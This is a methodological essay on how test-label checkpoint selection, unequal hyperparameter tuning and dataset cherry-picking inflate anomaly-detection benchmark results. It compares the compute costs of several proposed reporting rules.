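Suppose a paper introduces a new deep detector for tabular data. Its developers tried it on 25 datasets and kept the ten where it performed best. On each, they trained 60 configurations, saving the checkpoint with the best test AUROC for each configuration. They then ran the best configuration with two more seeds and reported the best of the three runs. They ran two deep baselines once per dataset with default settings. The paper lists the final hyperparameters and reports a mean AUROC of 0.91, against 0.86 for the better baseline.

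The use of test labels, unequal tuning and the choice of datasets make this comparison misleading. If each training run took an hour, the search alone took 600 hours. The last column below gives the extra time each rule would require.

| Rule | Reveals | Misses | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| List final values | nothing | all three problems | 0 |
| *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* | test labels, 60 trials | size of the effect, 15 dropped datasets | 0 |
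| Lu and Yan | test labels, gap to the default | number of trials, dropped datasets | 20 |
| Hossain and colleagues | effect of the best epoch, unstable results | dropped datasets, perhaps unequal tuning | 250 |
| Klüttermann and colleagues | favourable datasets and settings | test labels used for stopping | 6,000 |

The 2020 checklist asks authors to explain excluded data, but only "for all datasets used", so it doesn't cover the 15 datasets left out of the paper. Running two more seeds of the default configuration would take Lu and Yan 20 hours, assuming the grid already included it. The final-checkpoint scores require no extra computation if the inventors saved them during training.

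For Hossain and colleagues, the estimate assumes ten seeds for all three detectors, or 300 runs, of which the paper already has 50. They say their practices take few resources to adopt, but that depends on what "same budget" means. If it means only the same length of training, the baselines keep their defaults and the unequal tuning remains. If it also covers the search, giving each baseline 60 configurations adds about 1,200 hours. Hossain and colleagues left one graph out of their baseline tuning because of the computation required. Their validation rule also needs some labelled anomalies. Without them, the inventors would have to use the final checkpoint or one chosen on normal data.

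Running three detectors with ten random configurations each on 200 datasets takes 6,000 runs, or 6,000 hours at one hour per run. This is realistic for kNN but far less so for deep networks. It would also leave some of the inflation in place, because a detector's inventors could still save the epoch with the best test score in each run. Scenarios wouldn't prevent this either, though readers might learn from them that only two of the ten datasets resemble their own problem.

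A tuning split, by contrast, can save computation. Suppose the inventors set aside two of the ten datasets and tuned all three detectors on them with 60 configurations each. This takes 360 hours, and testing each detector's best configuration on the other eight datasets with three seeds takes another 72. Each detector gets the same number of trials, and the total of 432 hours is less than the 600 that the inventors spent on their own detector. But two datasets may be too few to find settings that work on the other eight.

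Saving the outputs takes even less computation. Lu and Yan's main runs of the UB-GOLD detectors took an estimated 2,900 core-hours, but splitting the test graphs in half and choosing the checkpoints again took one core-hour because they had stored the scores. If researchers released the labels and every data point's score at every checkpoint, readers could repeat the selection under another rule without training anything.

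Released outputs cover only the runs that researchers kept. They leave out uncounted trials from earlier development, which may have led a method's inventors to a favourable hyperparameter range. Researchers could therefore answer every question on a checklist truthfully and still publish an uneven comparison.
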